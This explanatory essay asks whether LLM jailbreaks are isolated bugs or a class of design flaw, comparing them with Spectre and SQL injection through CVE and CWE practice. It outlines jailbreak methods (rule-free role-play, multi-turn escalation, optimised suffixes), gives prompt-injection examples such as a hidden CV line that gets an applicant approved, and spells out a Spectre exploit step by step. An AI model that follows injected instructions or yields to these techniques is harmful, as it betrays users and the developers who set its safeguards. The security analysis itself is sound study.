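# Are jailbreaks single bugs or a class of design flaw? A comparison with Spectre and SQL injection

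## What separates a single bug from a class of vulnerability?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce material its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks work only on the model they were written for, while others work on models from several companies. Spectre and SQL injection also affected products from more than one company, and neither came from one mistake in one product. Spectre, which researchers made public in 2018, arose because nearly all fast processors predict which instructions will come next and start on them early. SQL injection arises when a program inserts a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as an instruction. Whether jailbreaks belong with these flaws depends on what makes a flaw a class of vulnerability, which security engineers had terms for before chatbots came into wide use.

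### How a model comes to refuse

A language model learns to continue text by training on a vast amount of it, much of it from the internet. Some of that text is vile or dangerous, and the model can imitate that too. Developers therefore add restraints. They give the model further safety training, using examples and human feedback, so that it follows acceptable requests and refuses others. Whoever deploys the model can use a system prompt to place standing instructions ahead of the user's conversation. Companies also run safeguard classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that monitor inputs or outputs and block what they classify as harmful. According to the Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that may well be harmless, because a wide margin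 lets fewer harmful ones through.

Safety training does not reliably remove a model's ability to produce what it is trained to refuse. Mark Russinovich and three colleagues at Microsoft, writing in ACM Queue in 2024, describe jailbreaks as attempts to narrow the gap between what the safeguards allow a model to generate and everything it could generate. Developers can train on only so many examples of refusal, and the user's messages and the model's own replies can lead a conversation into situations where that training no longer works. A user may ask the model to play a character without rules, or escalate over many turns so that each request builds on the last answer. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can also compute a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added after a request.

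Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the developer's rules are the target. In prompt injection, a third party hides text in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it as an instruction. Russinovich and colleagues describe a model that is asked to summarise an email and instead carries out an order in the email's body. Such an order could make an assistant send private data to an outside server. They trace the problem to the lack of any rigorous separation between instructions and data in current models, which is why prompt injection resembles SQL injection more closely than jailbreaking does. Resilient Cyber counts jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, but this usage blurs a practical difference, because the victim of prompt injection is usually a user who did nothing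 wrong, whereas a jailbreaker wants the safeguards to fail.

### Instance, product and category

The vocabulary comes from four researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The institute houses the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which passes reports of flaws from the people who find them to the companies that have to fix them. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received the same kind of catalogue numbers as flaws in ordinary software.

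They adopt the centre's definition of a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, whether or not the policy has been spelled out. A coding error can cause one, but so can a design decision or a change in the surroundings. One of the four often gives the example that buildings had no aircraft-related vulnerabilities until people built aircraft. On this definition, a jailbreak is a vulnerability if "the model shall refuse this" counts as a security policy, and some of the later disagreement is about whether it does. A fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, while a mitigation, such as a filter on incoming traffic, leaves the vulnerability in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful.

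Spring and colleagues sort vulnerabilities along two independent axes, one of which is how narrowly people identify the flaw. The narrowest level is an instance, a particular computer that runs a vulnerable product. The next level is the vulnerability in the product itself, which usually gets a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The broadest level is a category, and the best-known catalogue of categories is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). "Buffer overflow", in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, is a CWE entry. If two web browsers each have a buffer overflow, each flaw gets its own CVE number under that entry.

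A recent CVE record for a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, identifies both the bug and its class. The record, displayed by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, lists the affected versions, among them everything from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, so an administrator can tell whether to upgrade. It also names the category, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", so programmers elsewhere can learn what mistake to avoid. Jailbreaks don't have a settled category. According to the CWE-1427 guidance for analysts, which CIRCL reproduces, the root cause might be a different weakness when jailbreaking is the core concern.

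Giving something a CVE number puts it, in practice, on many people's list of things to fix. When US government rules require a federal agency to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the National Vulnerability Database", where every entry must have a CVE number.

A vulnerability class is a set of many vulnerabilities that share one underlying cause. Vendors can still fix individual vulnerabilities in a class, as they regularly do with buffer overflows.

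### Why implementations inherit flaws

The other axis is the level of abstraction at which the flaw sits, and it says more about cures.

A configuration vulnerability affects one installation. For example, an administrator might leave the main program directory of a Linux server writable by any user. The software itself isn't flawed, and the administrator can fix the problem by restricting access to the directory. An implementation vulnerability is in the code a vendor ships, such as a buffer overflow in the machine-learning library TensorFlow, and the vendor has to release a new version. A protocol vulnerability is in the agreed rules devices use to exchange information. Bluetooth had one in 2019 (CVE-2019-9506). An algorithm vulnerability is in a mathematical procedure that protocols and programs rely on. MD5, for example, condenses a file into a short fingerprint, and by 2008 researchers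 had practical ways to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

A company can write flawless Bluetooth code and still ship the Bluetooth flaw, because its product must follow the protocol to work with other companies' products. Similarly, a protocol that relies on MD5 to prove a document genuine inherits MD5's weakness, and so does every program that implements the protocol. Workarounds may reduce the exposure, but careful programming can't remove a weakness that the specification requires.

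The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, set a test for whether products share one vulnerability or each have their own. If there is no secure way to use a specification or function, the organisations that assign CVE numbers must give its flaw one shared number. If a secure way exists, each product that failed to use it gets its own number. When an organisation is unsure, it should assign separate numbers.

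Spring and colleagues illustrate an earlier edition of this rule with floating-point arithmetic, which computers use to handle fractions by rounding. Rounding errors can lead to vulnerabilities, but programmers know how to handle them safely, so the fault lies with each program that fails to do so. A shared number therefore comes close to a finding that the design is to blame. It also shows that the standards body or the protocol's designer has to act, since no single vendor can fix the problem alone.

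### The note of March 2020

On 19 March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center published a note, VU#425163, about all neural-network classifiers trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly measures the network's error and adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce it. An attacker who can influence the input to such a classifier can force it to make arbitrary mistakes. The centre called this "a vulnerability in the algorithm".

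Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,L(f(\theta,x),y)$, where $x$ is an input, $y$ its label, $f$ the network and $L$ a measure of error. The true minimum often can't be computed, so gradient descent is used to find a good-enough approximation $\hat{\theta}$. The vulnerability is that an attacker can take an input $x$ that the network labels $y$ and find another input $x'$, within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, to which the network gives an arbitrarily different label $y'$. In the cases the centre knew of, the search took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time. In a 2019 demonstration on a closed course, stickers on the road made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

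The centre knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated inputs to the training data, but warned that this makes attacks much harder without guaranteeing that the model is safe. It also recommended ordinary defence in depth, meaning other protections around the model. Two other defences, cleaning up the input beforehand and hiding the gradient, fail against an attacker who knows about them. The centre notified no vendors because the advisory described no specific instance of the problem.

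The note is a precedent for how a security body handles a flaw at this level, but it is weak evidence about jailbreaks. Its definition suits images and sound better than text, because text cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps. Coaxing a chatbot into an answer also differs from making a classifier mislabel a picture.

Three of the note's four writers also worked on the 2020 paper, which takes the note through the normal stages of vulnerability handling. The first problem is scoring its severity. CVSS, the standard scale, runs from 0 to 10 and is based on the reasonable worst case. Because the same algorithm may be used in a music recommender or a car, the worst case is a car crash, so the score is 10.0. Spring and colleagues suspect that the score reflects a defect in the scale more than an exceptionally bad flaw.

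Analysis means finding out who is affected, what the root cause is and what can be done. Security teams struggle to find out who is affected because vendors rarely disclose which algorithms their products contain, and some might resist doing so on intellectual property grounds. Academic researchers were still working on the root cause. On countermeasures, the paper contrasts machine learning with SMB, a file-sharing protocol with a history of flaws. Administrators keep SMB services off the public internet, which helps a good deal even though it doesn't fix the flaws. Spring and colleagues knew of no public discussion of how to isolate a machine-learning algorithm from attackers in a comparable way.

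In coordinated disclosure, the finder normally tells vendors before the public so that a fix is ready when the flaw is announced. But the flaw described in VU#425163 had been public for years, and no list existed of the products that used the algorithm. Machine-learning researchers were also used to publishing attacks without warning anyone, which Spring and colleagues expected to conflict with the security community's norms.

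At the response stage, administrators scan for vulnerable systems and apply a fix or a mitigation. A simple scan was unlikely to work here. Flaws might be given numbers that nobody matched to deployed systems, or owners might learn exactly which of their systems were vulnerable but have nothing to install. Even then, owners could respond in a limited way, by deciding whether a system was worth the risk and restricting what it could access.

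The paper concluded that, by the letter of the rules, the note deserved a single CVE number, because nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent. Several of the paper's authors and the centre's analysts still thought it belonged with the categories. Nobody owns gradient descent the way a standards body owns a protocol, and some models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations have also committed to fixing anything with a CVE number promptly, which is awkward when the only remedy is defence in depth. The paper does not resolve the dispute.

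The paper also discusses assigning CVE numbers to trained models instead of the algorithm. This allows more concrete advice. For example, an operator could switch to infrared cameras to counter a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two popular object detectors. But every trained model of the time was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so each new model would have been released with open CVE numbers.

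### Where jailbreaks fit

Jailbreaks have been reported both as single bugs and as systemic flaws. The CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) presents one jailbreak as a vulnerability in one product. Three months later, the center published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which presents two jailbreaks as systemic across various services. OpenAI (2025), which assigns CVE numbers for its own products, excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and asks people to report them through separate safety channels.

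Russinovich and colleagues, in ACM Queue, call jailbreaks inherent to language models because gradual escalation also works on people, so a model that continues text as a person would is behaving correctly when this succeeds. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic wrote on 30 June 2026 that full robustness is probably impossible for any model. By contrast, Dempsey (2021) argued in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* that AI models are software whose flaws belong in ordinary vulnerability disclosure, though he wrote about attacks on AI in general and expected no single solution.

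Calling a flaw inherent can also be a reason not to give it a CVE number. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that all machine-learning systems are susceptible to adversarial inputs, including jailbreak prompts, so a CVE number for one model doesn't identify anything to repair, and the failure lies with the application that did not catch the input. NVIDIA is a vendor with an interest in the answer, but a working group of the CVE Board (2025) also found that most AI issues arise in applications. NVIDIA's further premise, that CVE numbers exist for fixable weaknesses, fits poorly with the current rules. The CVE Program wants numbers assigned whether or not a fix is available, and forbids basing the decision solely on the fact that the technology is AI. It does advise against counting the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability,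 unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A jailbreak that only evades a safeguard classifier might well fall under that advice.

The word "inherent" thus bundles together several claims that can be true or false separately. A comparison of jailbreaks with Spectre and SQL injection needs five properties:

1. One shared cause. Two browsers with buffer overflows contain the same kind of mistake, made twice. Two Bluetooth devices with the 2019 flaw contain one mistake, which both makers had to copy. Jailbreaks that look alike could be either.
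2. Spread across vendors. This is a matter of measurement: does an attack devised on one company's product work on another's? Spread suggests a shared cause without proving it, since separate teams can make the same error.
3. A cause tied to useful function. A flaw is design-inherent if it comes from a feature the system needs in order to do its job, so that removing the flaw costs some of the function. MD5's weakness was not of this kind, because other algorithms produce fingerprints just as well.
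4. A cure at the root. The CVE test applies here: is there a secure way to use the design, or only mitigation? A cure may exist and cost too much, and a flaw with no necessary tie to function may still lack a known cure.
5. Who has to act. It may be an administrator, one vendor, a standards body or a whole industry. Language models have identifiable vendors, unlike gradient descent, but no standards body owns the training methods they have in common.

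## Why could Spectre not simply be patched?

Spectre comes from speculative execution, a technique that Intel, AMD, ARM and their competitors all use to make processors faster. A processor runs a program as a list of small instructions, such as fetching a number from memory or adding two numbers. At some instructions, called branches, the processor either continues down the list or jumps to another part of it, depending on the result of a comparison. That comparison may need a number that is still on its way from main memory. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) puts the wait at up to several hundred clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.

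The processor works ahead while it waits. A component called the branch predictor guesses which way the branch will go, mostly from how earlier branches went. The processor saves a checkpoint of its registers, the few slots that hold the numbers it is working on, and starts executing along the guessed path. If the guess is right, it keeps the results and has saved time. If not, it restores the checkpoint and takes the other path, and has lost little time compared with idling.

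Designers knew that processors executed wrong instructions in this way, but assumed it didn't matter for security because the program's results still came out right. But restoring the checkpoint doesn't undo changes to the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Whatever the processor fetched on a wrong guess stays there. A program can't look inside the cache, but it can time its own reads to work out which data is there, because cached data arrives sooner.

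### Reading a secret through an array

Kocher and colleagues illustrate the first variant of Spectre with two lines of code:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

An array is a numbered row of values in memory. Suppose that `array1` has 16 values, numbered 0 to 15, and that an outsider supplies `x`. The first line is a bounds check. Without it, a large `x` would make the program read past the end of `array1` into whatever lies beyond, which could be a password. The second line takes the value at position `x` and uses it to choose a place in a larger array. The attack then goes as follows:

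1. The attacker calls the code repeatedly with valid values of `x`, so the branch predictor comes to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker pushes `array1_size` and `array2` out of the cache, for example by reading a lot of unrelated data.
3. The attacker supplies an `x` far out of range, chosen so that `array1[x]` falls on a secret byte $k$. The processor needs `array1_size` to perform the check and has to wait for it. Meanwhile it goes by the prediction that the check will pass.
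4. Working ahead, the processor reads $k$, multiplies it by 256 and requests the value at that position in `array2`.
5. `array1_size` arrives, the check fails and the processor restores its registers. Officially the program never read $k$. But the piece of `array2` at position $256k$ is now in the cache.
6. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker times a read at each of the 256 possible positions. If the fast one is at $256 \times 115$, the secret byte was 115, the code for the letter "s".

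By repeating this byte by byte, Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes a second on a Surface Pro 3 tablet with unoptimised code. They also wrote a JavaScript program that read private memory of the Chrome browser process it was running in. This mattered because browsers run JavaScript from any web page a person visits.

The victim's code contains no programming mistake. Its author wrote the bounds check recommended in security guides, and the processor executed it with the correct result. The second variant needs no bounds check, because it exploits indirect branches, which jump to an address that the program computes as it runs. The attacker trains the predictor to send the victim briefly to a gadget, a fragment of the victim's own code that happens to leak data.

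Kocher and colleagues confirmed the flaw on several generations of Intel chips, on AMD's Ryzen and on Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips based on ARM designs. It affected many companies' products, but the whole family was listed under two CVE numbers, CVE-2017-5753 and CVE-2017-5715, which is how the CVE rules treat a flaw in a shared design. Spectre differs from the 2019 Bluetooth flaw because no specification required chip makers to use speculative execution. They built their own predictors, which behave differently enough that some of the tests worked on one Intel generation and failed on another. But they all used the same technique and assumed that abandoned work leaves no usable trace.

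### Meltdown had a cure

Researchers disclosed a second flaw, Meltdown, on the same day in January 2018. Like Spectre, it relies on instructions that the processor executes and then abandons, and on reading the traces they leave in the cache, but it breaks a different barrier.

The kernel is the core of an operating system and handles every program's data. Operating systems used to map the kernel's memory into each program's address space, the range of memory the program can refer to, because this was faster. A permission flag marked the kernel's memory off limits to the program. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) traces the flaw to processors that do not enforce this flag on instructions they will later abandon. A program could therefore request kernel data and leak it through the cache before the processor raised the error. *Meltdown* (2018) describes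 an attack that did this at up to 503 kilobytes a second, even assuming the operating system had no bugs.

The fix for Meltdown was to remove the kernel's memory from the program's memory map, so that the program could not request it. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) explains that the computer must then switch between two sets of memory maps each time a program calls the kernel and again when control returns, with some added overhead for copying data. Programs that call the kernel often therefore slow down more. According to *Fallout* (2019), all major operating systems adopted the change, and Intel later sold Meltdown-resistant processors to consumers. The Foreshadow attacks could still reach memory outside the program's map. *Fallout* then demonstrated that an ordinary program could read data the kernel had recently written, even on the new processors, so their owners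 could not safely rely on the hardware protection alone.

Meltdown came from a check that some processors made too late. In January 2018 Kocher and colleagues described it as specific to Intel. Fast processors that resisted Meltdown were therefore already on sale, which is good evidence that speed didn't depend on the flaw. Isolating the kernel does nothing against Spectre, which tricks a program into reading memory it is allowed to read. The two flaws were published on the same date and leaked data through the same cache, but these similarities didn't show which one could be fixed.

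### What the defences cost

Stopping speculative execution would prevent Spectre, but most processors have no switch for that. Intel's do have an instruction, LFENCE, that holds back later memory reads until earlier work is complete. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, could insert it after every branch. Kocher and colleagues expected this to slow programs severely, and all existing software would need recompiling. Hiding speculative reads from the cache would not be enough, because a secret can also affect how busy the memory bus or the multiplication unit is, and an attacker can detect that by timing them. The researchers regarded every software and firmware measure as a "stop-gap".

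An instruction set architecture is the contract between hardware and software. It specifies what each instruction must do, but it didn't specify what a processor may reveal while doing it, so programmers couldn't tell whether a given piece of code was safe on current chips, let alone future ones. "Spectre Attacks: Exploiting Speculative Execution" proposed adding those limits to the contract as a long-term fix.

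In the meantime, firmware dealt with part of the second variant. Intel updated its microcode, a layer of control code inside the processor, to stop two programs running side by side on one core from sharing branch predictions. Compiler writers added the retpoline, a sequence of instructions that replaces an indirect branch so that the processor never uses the poisoned prediction. Instead, the processor uses another predictor, which happens to take priority on Intel chips.

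Browsers were the hardest to protect because they are designed to run strangers' code. Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, tested defences in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Most of their measurements come from Octane, a JavaScript benchmark, so they measure the slowdown of browser code, not of a whole computer.

| Defence in V8 | Aimed at | Slowdown | Workload |
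|---|---|---|---|
| LFENCE at every branch | First variant | 2.8×, up to 5× on some items | Octane |
| Retpoline at every generated indirect jump | Second variant | 1.52× | Octane |
| Masking array positions | Out-of-range array reads | 10% | Octane |
| "Poisoning" reads after any wrong guess at a branch | First variant, including confusion of data types | 19% | Octane |
| Masking every memory access | Out-of-range reads | 10–20% | WebAssembly programs |

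Masking slows the program less because the processor can keep executing speculatively. The compiler adds a multiplication that leaves a valid array position unchanged and turns an invalid one into zero, so a wrong prediction leads only to a harmless read. The multiplication never changes anything in correct execution, so it looks redundant. A V8 engineer once introduced an optimisation that accidentally removed these protections.

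Chrome shipped some of the defences in versions 64 to 67. Its developers also disabled a shared-memory feature that attackers could use to build a precise clock. They then shifted their strategy entirely to site isolation, which puts pages from different websites into separate processes. A malicious page may still be able to read all the memory of its own process, but that memory no longer contains another site's passwords.

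### What software alone can guarantee

McIlroy and colleagues had a general argument for giving up on the other defences. They distinguish a processor's architectural state, which programs are supposed to see, from its microarchitectural state, which includes the contents of the cache and the predictor's records. Many microarchitectural states correspond to the same architectural state. A program gets the same results in all of them but may take different amounts of time, because caches and predictors exist to make some cases faster than others. A program with a clock can therefore learn something about the microarchitectural state.

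Making the clock coarser doesn't prevent this. On a processor running at 3 gigahertz, finding data in the fastest cache instead of the next one saves about 3 nanoseconds, whereas the clocks available to programs typically tick every 1,000. But the attacker can repeat the operation until the differences add up to a tick. If the clock has average rate $r$ and never strays more than $B$ from it, and the fast and slow cases differ by $\delta$ steps, McIlroy and colleagues give the number of repetitions as

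$$\left\lceil \frac{\max(B,\,B/r)}{\delta} \right\rceil.$$

The processor could stop an attacker from repeating the optimisation by shutting it off after a fixed number of uses, but the optimisation would then save only a fixed amount of time, which becomes negligible in a long program. The processor could also make programs wait for as long as the optimisation had saved them, but that would cancel the benefit too.

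Speculation makes this leak far more serious because it can expose data that the program should never have accessed. McIlroy and colleagues conclude that in most programming languages with a timer, on most processors of the time, an attacker can write a "universal read gadget", an ordinary-looking procedure that can read any memory in its own process. They built working examples in C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly. The C++ version leaked over a kilobyte a second with 99.99 percent accuracy, and the JavaScript version, using a coarse timer, leaked over 10 bytes a second.

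"Spectre is here to stay" proves one defence correct in a mathematical model of a processor. When the processor guesses wrongly, "poisoned" code can read only locations it could also read in correct execution, provided that memory address zero holds no secret. The model covers wrong guesses about ordinary branches and leaves out multiple cores and threads. An attacker using variant 2 can jump past the protective instructions. Variant 4 "defeats everything we could think of", according to the paper. It exploits the processor's guess that a read doesn't depend on an earlier write, which can leave the processor briefly working with an outdated value. Protecting just one part of V8 against it would have meant redesigning the compiler's back end, with no guarantee of covering every case.

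Some of these conclusions are stronger than others. The argument about clocks applies to any machine whose hidden state affects its speed. The claim that no comprehensive software defence was known comes from experienced engineers describing the hardware of 2019, and a better idea could overturn it. That claim also assumes that the attacker's code has a timer and shares an address space with the secret. Site isolation removes the shared address space but then relies on the processor to keep one process from influencing predictions in another. McIlroy and colleagues called protection in future hardware an open design problem.

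Spectre exploits speculative execution, which processors use to run faster. A processor that never speculated would avoid the flaw and still compute the same answers, but buyers would have to accept a much slower machine.

### The variants of 2025 and 2026

After 2018, processor makers defended against the second variant mainly with domain isolation, which is meant to stop predictions trained by one program from steering the kernel or another program. Intel's eIBRS restricts predictions by privilege level, and a command called IBPB clears the predictor when the processor switches between tasks. Researchers have since found ways around both.

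In May 2025, *Branch Privilege Injection*, by Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi of ETH Zurich, showed that the branch predictor receives updates about branches and changes in privilege separately, and can process them in the wrong order. A prediction trained by an ordinary program may then be labelled as the kernel's. The news site Techzine reports that the flaw affects Intel processors from the ninth generation on, and possibly from the seventh. Intel responded with a microcode update. Its announcement, *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), put the effect on standard benchmarks within normal variation between runs, while Fletch's *Branch Privilege Injection (CVE-2024-45332)* reports a slowdown of up to 2.7 percent on the Alder Lake generation.

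The same month, *Training Solo*, a paper from the VUSec security group at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, showed that even perfect isolation from outsiders' training does not protect the kernel if the kernel's own branches can train the predictor. Linux lets any program give the kernel a small filter to run, and an attacker can use the filter to shape the kernel's branch history. The attack leaked 1.7 kilobytes a second, including on Intel's newest core. The researchers also found two hardware faults that broke the isolation, one of which leaked data at 17 kilobytes a second. Intel created a new instruction to block the use of branch history, and worked with Linux developers to move vulnerable branches to safer positions in memory. Microcode updates repaired the wiping command.

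VMScape, another ETH Zurich attack, followed in September 2025. Cloud companies run several customers' virtual machines on one computer and rely on host software to keep them apart. On every AMD Zen processor up to Zen 5, according to the researchers' summary quoted by Openwall (2025), the predictor could not distinguish the host from its guests. A malicious guest could therefore read memory from QEMU, a program on the host that helps to run the virtual machines. SC Media reports that the attack read 32 bytes a second and succeeded 43 percent of the time. The fix was to wipe the predictor whenever control passes from a guest back to such a program, with a typical slowdown of about 1 percent according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*.

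Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT found a gap in the timing of these defences in 2026. The processor cleans its predictor shortly before using it, and an attacker can contaminate it again in between by triggering an interrupt, which makes the processor drop its current work and run other code. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* describes the gap in AMD's Safe RET defence as only two instructions wide and usually lasting tens of nanoseconds. On an AMD Zen 2 machine, the attack found and leaked the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts, at about five bytes a second. On Intel chips, the researchers produced the wrong guesses but did not demonstrate a complete leak.

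AMD attributed the problem to the way Linux implements Safe RET, and a kernel patch corrected it. Intel planned no further measures, though it paid the researchers a bounty. Digital Trends attributes Intel's decision to the number of conditions an attacker would need, while Xakep's *TONTOU-атака обходит защиту от Spectre v2 на процессорах AMD и Intel* (2026) reports that Intel considered the technique covered by its existing guidance.

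The latest case, Branch Target Reuse, dates from 29 September 2026. It affects just-in-time compilers, which generate machine instructions while a program is running and may later replace old code with new code in the same place. The predictor can still hold a destination from the old code and send the processor into the middle of a new instruction, where it reads the bytes as a different instruction. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, lists three vendors, but the demonstrated exploits ran on Intel machines with Linux. They leaked 5.4 and 5.7 kilobytes a second, according to TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks*. They worked despite constant blinding, a defence that disguises the numbers in a program so that attackers can't use them to smuggle in instructions. Linux developers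 and Oracle issued mitigations. Mozilla focused on site isolation because wiping the predictor would probably work but slow the browser.

Most of these discoveries received their own CVE numbers and patches, even though speculation remained in place. In that sense vendors patch Spectre regularly, but they can't issue one patch that prevents the next variant. Not every new technique counts as a new vulnerability. In *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution*, AMD treats a method of chaining speculative gadgets as a further use of known Spectre flaws, mainly the first variant, and leaves its guidance unchanged.

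### How much attackers use it

Public accounts of the 2025 and 2026 attacks describe laboratory exploits and name no victims. OffSeq's *VMScape attack* reports no known exploits of VMScape in the wild. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* points out that academic work of this kind normally stops at a proof of concept, because that is enough to get manufacturers to respond. Some earlier attacks on virtual machines assumed that the attacker had already installed malware on the host, which would already have compromised it. VMScape does not require this, so it is a more realistic threat to cloud providers.

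Spectre is hard to exploit in practice. The attacker usually has to run code on the victim's processor and know that model's behaviour in detail. The MIT attack took around 18 minutes per attempt, and a criminal who can already run code on a machine may have easier ways to steal from it. Still, the lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for most flaws. Spectre only reads memory and changes nothing in the state that programs can see, so a successful theft need not leave a damaged file or a crashed program to investigate.

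## Why did SQL injection have a cure, and do language models have one?

Attackers have used SQL injection to break into thousands of organisations. Nobody has reported break-ins on that scale using Spectre. Yet programmers have had a complete cure for SQL injection for more than twenty years, and it doesn't limit what a program can do.

SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases. Suppose a bank's website shows customers their balance. For a customer called Tom, the programmer wants the site to send the database this command, adapted from OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit software-security foundation:

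```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'
```

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. A careless program builds the command by gluing together some fixed text, whatever the visitor typed and a closing quotation mark. If a visitor types `tom' or '1'='1` as a name, the result is:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
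```

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row and the database returns every customer's balance.

A parameterised query leaves a gap where the name should go:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The database works out the structure of this command (one table, one column, one comparison) before it receives the visitor's text. The program then supplies the text separately as the value for the question mark. The database looks for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds none. Nothing the visitor types can change the command's structure, so programmers don't have to guess which inputs might be dangerous.

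Checking or cleaning the input does require such guesses. Those techniques are brittle and attackers can often get round them, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The parameterised query has one limit. Its question mark can stand for a value but not for a table or column name, so a program that lets visitors choose a column has to match their choice against a fixed list. OWASP regards needing to do this for table and column names as a sign of poor design.

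A secure version of the query does everything the vulnerable one did, so SQL injection isn't inherent in the design. Because a secure way to use the database exists, each product that doesn't use it has its own vulnerability and qualifies for a separate CVE number under the CVE Program's rules.

### A cure that every programmer has to apply

Histories of SQL injection usually begin with *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), published in the hacker magazine Phrack. Most of the flaws it described were new to the public. MySQL, a widely used database, added support for parameterised queries in June 2004. By 2007, MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CWE list, was using the term "unforgivable" for flaws that come from a well-documented mistake and are trivial to exploit.

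In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C puts the peak of SQL injection attacks around 2010. He argues that a decade of break-ins then led to better defaults, and that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites".

SQL injection still ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. The ranking draws on 39,080 CVE records, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), and combines how often a weakness appears with how severe it is. @IT's *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026) gives the scores: 60.38 for cross-site scripting, a related attack on web pages, 28.72 for SQL injection and 13.64 for the weakness in third place. The 2024 alert from CISA and the FBI followed a campaign in which criminals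 exploited SQL injection in a file-transfer product and reached thousands of organisations that used it.

The two claims measure different things, however. CVE records mostly describe flaws in products that many organisations install, so a count of them can't show what share of the world's websites is open to attack. SQL injection's rise from third to second may also partly reflect a change in how MITRE counts weaknesses. That year, MITRE stopped merging specific weaknesses into broader ones, and out-of-bounds writing, a memory error, fell from second to fifth. According to @IT, the change brought several kinds of buffer overflow onto the list separately. In OWASP's top ten, injection of all kinds fell from third to fifth between 2021 and 2025, as GitLab's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) reports, though a rank can fall simply because other problems have grown. David C may well be right about websites,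 but "rarely seen" is too optimistic for software in general.

SQL injection persists because programmers must parameterise each query, and missing one can leave a vulnerability. CISA and the FBI therefore want manufacturers to give their programmers libraries that parameterise queries by default, and to check each code submission for unsafe queries. A CISA review of August 2026 found that known weaknesses persist across software. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5 percent of the entries in the agency's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack belong to weaknesses that have made MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames organisational culture. Help Net Security objects that the review doesn't explain why years of voluntary pledges by software makers achieved so little.

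### One stream of text

Prompt injection looks like the same mistake. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruiter's program that instructs a model to score job applicants and then pastes in each applicant's CV. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The program has combined an outsider's text with its own instructions, just as the bank's website did. David C wrote his article because he kept meeting web-security specialists who assumed that the same kind of cure would work.

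The cure doesn't carry over to language models, he argues, because they have no equivalent of a database's separation between executing instructions and storing or comparing data. A parameterised query ensures that the database treats the visitor's text only as data. A language model uses all the text so far to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It receives the system prompt, the recruiter's instructions and the CV as a single sequence, and no later stage handles the CV differently.

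Ordinary computers also keep programs and data in the same memory, and engineers have managed to add a boundary afterwards, so sharing one sequence doesn't by itself rule out a cure. David C himself cites ARM's Memory Tagging Extension, which lets a processor label pieces of memory and enforce the labels. Developers can label text for a language model too, but the processor compares labels with a fixed circuit that no input can change, whereas a model's response to a label comes from the same learned computation that processes the hostile text. Also, a database never has to run a command it finds in a customer's name, but people sometimes want a model to follow instructions it finds in data. For example, a user may ask an assistant to work through the to-do list in a colleague's email.

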